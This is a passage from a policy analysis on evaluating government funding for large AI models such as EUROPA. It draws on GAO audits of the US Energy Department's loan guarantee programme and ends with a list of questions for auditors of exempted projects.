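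A *written forecast* should cover what will happen with the money and what would happen without it. For EUROPA, officials might have written:

| By the end of 2027 | Without the prize | With the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Domyn releases a model with at least 400 billion parameters | 60% | 75% |
| It publishes the weights | 25% | 70% |
| The model covers all 24 official EU languages | 15% | 70% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the Commission would be paying for. Most of the additionality would be in openness and languages, so an evaluation that checked only whether a large model appeared would miss it. Nobody can check the "without" column directly, but over many projects a funder can see whether events it rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time, and give less weight to forecasts from officials who are always too hopeful. The company should make its own forecast before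 it knows whether it has won.

*Independent model tests* reduce a developer's temptation to choose flattering benchmarks. The tester should write new questions and keep them secret until the developer has submitted its final model. Because EUROPA must publish its weights, anyone can repeat the tests. For a closed model such as Cohere's, the funding contract has to guarantee access to the model. The contract should also cover access to the training records, which Artificial Analysis lacked when it checked Motif's model.

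The nearest substitute for Howell's method is to compare a project with rejected bidders. Because winners usually start ahead, the evaluator should compare how much each side improved. If the winner's score on a fixed test rises from 20 to 45, while the average for two rejected developers rises from 18 to 35, the gains are 25 and 17 points, which suggests an effect of about 8 points. But with so few companies, one brilliant engineer could account for the whole difference, and the winner might have improved faster even without the funding.

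Some rejected bidders are especially useful for evaluation. If České Radiokomunikace loses the gigafactory tender, it will operate its data centre near Prague anyway, which will show what one bidder builds without EU money. Bids on the tender's reserve list are also useful because they passed every test. EuroHPC JU could require all bidders to report their progress for five years, but it would have to make this a condition of entry because losers have little reason to agree once the competition is over.

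### American audits of energy loans

The AI programmes are too new to have produced much audit evidence. The US Energy Department's loan guarantee programme, running since 2005, is similar in some ways: it supports large projects that use new technology, and it faces pressure to move quickly. If a company defaults on a guaranteed loan, the government repays the lender. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has scrutinised the programme for years.

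GAO's *Department of Energy* (2010) covers the first ten conditional commitments, which are promises to guarantee a loan if the applicant meets certain terms. In at least five cases, the department made the commitment before it had all the final reports from outside reviewers, including one case in which it had none. Officials said they had fast-tracked that project because of its "strong business fundamentals", but the missing reviews were supposed to establish whether those fundamentals were strong. Applicants pay for the reviews, so those who got an early commitment could also delay a cost that others had to pay before getting theirs.

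GAO also found unequal treatment between technologies. Nuclear projects that missed the first selection could wait in a queue in case more money became available. The department rejected other projects outright, and their applicants had to pay new fees of $75,000 to $800,000 to reapply. It gave one nuclear fuel applicant extra time to meet technical and financial requirements, but rejected applicants with other technologies for missing similar requirements. The department had no analysis or document explaining the difference.

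Rejected applicants had no formal appeal, but the department reconsidered some applications "as a courtesy". Some applicants did not know that they could ask for this. GAO accepted that unequal treatment can be justified, but recommended that the department first define when it would be allowed and require "clear and compelling grounds". The department replied that it treated applicants consistently within each call.

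#### Skipped steps

GAO's *DOE Loan Guarantees* (2012) checked 13 applications against the Department of Energy's manual. The department had followed most of its process but departed from it at least once in 11 of the 13 cases.

| Step | Not done | Impossible to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the credit board before detailed review | 6 | 0 |
| Final engineering report before commitment | 6 | 0 |
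| Final marketing report before commitment | 1 | 1 |
| White House budget office's review of the cost estimate | 3 | 7 |
| Background check on the applicant | 2 | 1 |
| Ranking of projects for faster treatment | 0 | 8 |
| First technical review | 0 | 1 |
| Collection of the full fee | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 18 |

GAO examined six applications in full. For the other seven, it looked only at steps where it had already found problems, so the table can't show how often the department skipped steps in general.

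Officials explained that most departures from the manual followed newer practices they had not yet added to it. This may well be true, and some of the new practices were sensible, such as committing on the basis of draft engineering reports and waiting for the final versions before signing the guarantee. But officials switched between the old and new practices for several months, so an applicant's treatment depended partly on timing. They also said the credit board had verbally delegated its approval power, but the documents dated the delegation to June 2009, after the projects had advanced in May.

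The department chose four projects for faster treatment, but its files did not show how it had applied the ranking criteria or why it had passed over the other projects. One background check left open questions about a participant's role in a $17 billion bankruptcy. GAO also counted 82 gaps or inconsistencies in the paperwork, including 27 missing author names and 23 missing dates. Auditors can't tell whether an exception was justified or was a favour if officials do not record who made the decision and when.

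### Did the government lose money?

In 2012 GAO considered it too early to say whether the skipped steps would cause problems. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) covered a larger portfolio of 34 loans and guarantees, including direct loans to car manufacturers. Borrowers had defaulted on five of them, at an estimated cost of $807 million, or 3.7% of the $21.7 billion paid out.

GAO reported that the estimated lifetime cost of the whole portfolio to taxpayers had fallen from about $4.5 billion originally to $2.2 billion by November 2014. Most of the improvement came from a single loan for car manufacturing whose credit rating rose sharply. The estimate for the guarantee programme, where GAO had found the skipped steps, rose from $1.33 billion to $1.81 billion, mainly because of defaults.

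More recent figures are similar. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Portfolio* gives actual and estimated losses of $1.03 billion by September 2025, or 2.1% of the $49 billion paid out. That percentage slightly understates the risk, because many of the newer loans have had little time to fail.

The evidence doesn't support a link between the skipped steps and the defaults, because at most one of the five defaults could have been among the 13 applications that GAO checked in 2012. GAO left out three early applications because the department had reviewed them under a substantially different process. Two of these were from Solyndra, a solar manufacturer, and Beacon Power, an energy storage company, and both companies later defaulted. Two other defaults were on loans to carmakers from a separate programme.

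Even a complete match would have been hard to interpret. If skipping steps doubled the risk of default from 10% to 20%, a group of 13 loans would still have at most one default almost a quarter of the time. An auditor who saw that result could easily conclude that skipping the steps was harmless.

A project can fail even when officials follow every rule, because new technology is risky and competitors may cut their prices. GAO reported in 2014 that the department had made and paid out loans from 2009 to 2013 without a fully developed system for monitoring them. The five defaults happened in those years, but this doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented them.

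The clearest pattern in the 2015 report is that none of the 21 projects with a long-term contract to sell their output, or a similar arrangement, had defaulted, while five projects without one had. This is encouraging for the EU's use of off-take, but the energy contracts generally guaranteed revenue for 20 or 25 years. The gigafactory contracts last five years and might cover only about 9% of the smallest facility's computing time, so they would leave most of the commercial risk in place.

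In *DOE Loan Programs* (2025), GAO recommended that the Department of Energy confirm that projects are innovative at the time of a conditional commitment, to help ensure that the department complies with the law. GAO reports that the department refused. The loan office had grown from 104 employees in 2020 to 412 in 2024, so a staff shortage is no longer an obvious explanation for the refusal.

#### European and British audits

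The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget, has found weak results and unrealistic targets in EU policy on AI and chips, but it did not attribute either to exceptions. In 2024 it reported that the Commission had increased spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private co-financing. It also wanted the Commission to do more to ensure that the results were used. In a 2025 report on chips, it found the EU very unlikely to reach its target of 20% of the world market by 2030, since the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%.

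The Court's 2023 report on public procurement found that about 16% of reported procedures in 2021 were direct awards, made without competition. The share of procedures with a single bidder had nearly doubled in ten years, to more than 40%. These figures cover purchases of every kind by national and local authorities. They show that weak competition is common, but they don't measure how much extra the public paid because of it.

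In a 2024 study of AI in government, the UK's National Audit Office found that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI. The study covered how officials use AI, so it offers little guidance on subsidies for training models.

### Does a skipped appraisal save more than it costs?

Defenders of exceptions can reply that appraisals are often wrong and always take time. Both points have some support. In Howell's study, expert rankings did not predict success. The Energy Department's first estimate of its loan costs was twice the later one. Strict appraisal might also have blocked some of the department's successes. Its loans helped finance Tesla's first large factory in 2010 and the first five American solar plants of their type above 100 megawatts, according to the EFI Foundation's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs*.

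The appraisals still had some value. The department had rated all five of the loans that defaulted as risky from the start, three of them at CCC+, a very low credit grade. Even a score that predicts nothing can be useful for evaluation, because regression discontinuity requires only a fixed cutoff that nobody manipulates. A poor score with a strict cutoff therefore works almost like a lottery. Without a score, officials can't check later how accurate their judgment was.

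The cost of delay is easier to estimate. In the worked case from the section on the public share, the company earns €60 million after running costs in its first year of sales. Because the model becomes obsolete on a fixed date, a four-month appraisal would lose a third of that year's earnings, worth about €17 million in today's money. The appraisal could save €79 million if it stopped a project that would have wasted the whole grant, so it breaks even if it stops such a project about one time in six.

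Only 5 of the Energy Department's 34 loans (15%) defaulted, and the government recovered part of the money. No appraisal would have identified all five in advance. For a model that quickly becomes outdated, a separate four-month study may well cost more than it saves, and South Korea had a reasonable case for replacing its old feasibility study for AI research.

Urgency is a much weaker argument for skipping the steps that GAO found missing. Dating a document or recording why one project moved ahead of others takes minutes. A background check takes longer, but it can run alongside the technical review. Engineering reports need not delay a decision either, because a funder can commit on a draft, as the Energy Department did, and withhold the money until the final version arrives. If officials skip the quick steps as well as the slow ones, urgency can't be the whole reason.

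Long procedures also carry risks, because a slow start can later put officials under pressure to review projects less thoroughly. Congress created the loan guarantee programme in 2005, but the department did not issue its first guarantee until 2009. Congress then gave it new money for projects that could start construction by September 2011, which left little time for careful review.

### Questions for an auditor

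An auditor of an exempted AI project should judge separately whether officials broke or bypassed a rule and whether the public lost anything as a result. Most audit questions concern only one of these.

1. *Which requirement did the project escape, and who had the power to allow it?* For South Korea's 4.7-trillion-won frontier programme, even this is unclear. The auditor should ask for the legal ground and the signed decision, since officials can reinterpret a verbal approval later.

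2. *When did officials write down their reasons?* File dates and email records can show whether the explanation came before the decision. A delegation of power dated a month after officials used it, as in the American case, is a bad sign.

3. *Who else could have qualified on the same grounds?* If officials gave one company more time, the auditor should look for others that missed the same requirement and check what happened to them. It also helps to ask companies that never applied, because the rule may have put them off.

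4. *What did officials expect with and without the money?* If there is no forecast from before the award, the auditor should say so and not accept one written afterwards. Board papers and letters from investors may show what the company would have done.

5. *What replaced the missing check, and could it still change the decision?* In South Korea, a lighter review of exempted projects may have ended only after lawmakers voted on the money. A review that arrives too late to stop or shrink a project is no substitute.

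6. *Did the developer use the public computers for the funded model?* The computing centre's logs can answer this. If EUROPA's model has 50 billion active parameters and the consortium trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the run should take nearly 4 million hours on JUPITER's chips at ordinary efficiency. If the logs show only 1 million, most of the training probably happened elsewhere. That may be perfectly legal, but it would mean that the public contributed less to the model than the announcement suggested.

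7. *Has anyone outside the company and the ministry tested the model?* The auditor should get the results for the version and tests that the contract named, including bad ones, and find out who chose the tests and who paid for them.

8. *Did officials change the terms after the award?* Extensions, softer milestones and extra payments are further exceptions, and each should have its own reasons and approval. The auditor should add up their cost, because several small changes can be worth more than the original waiver.

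9. *If the project failed, would the skipped step have revealed the problem?* A background check would not have predicted a fall in the price of computing, but an engineering report might have found that the design could not scale. The auditor should compare the cause of the failure with what the step normally covers, and leave the link open if the evidence does not settle it. If the project succeeded, officials still need to explain why they skipped the step, since the next project may not be so lucky.
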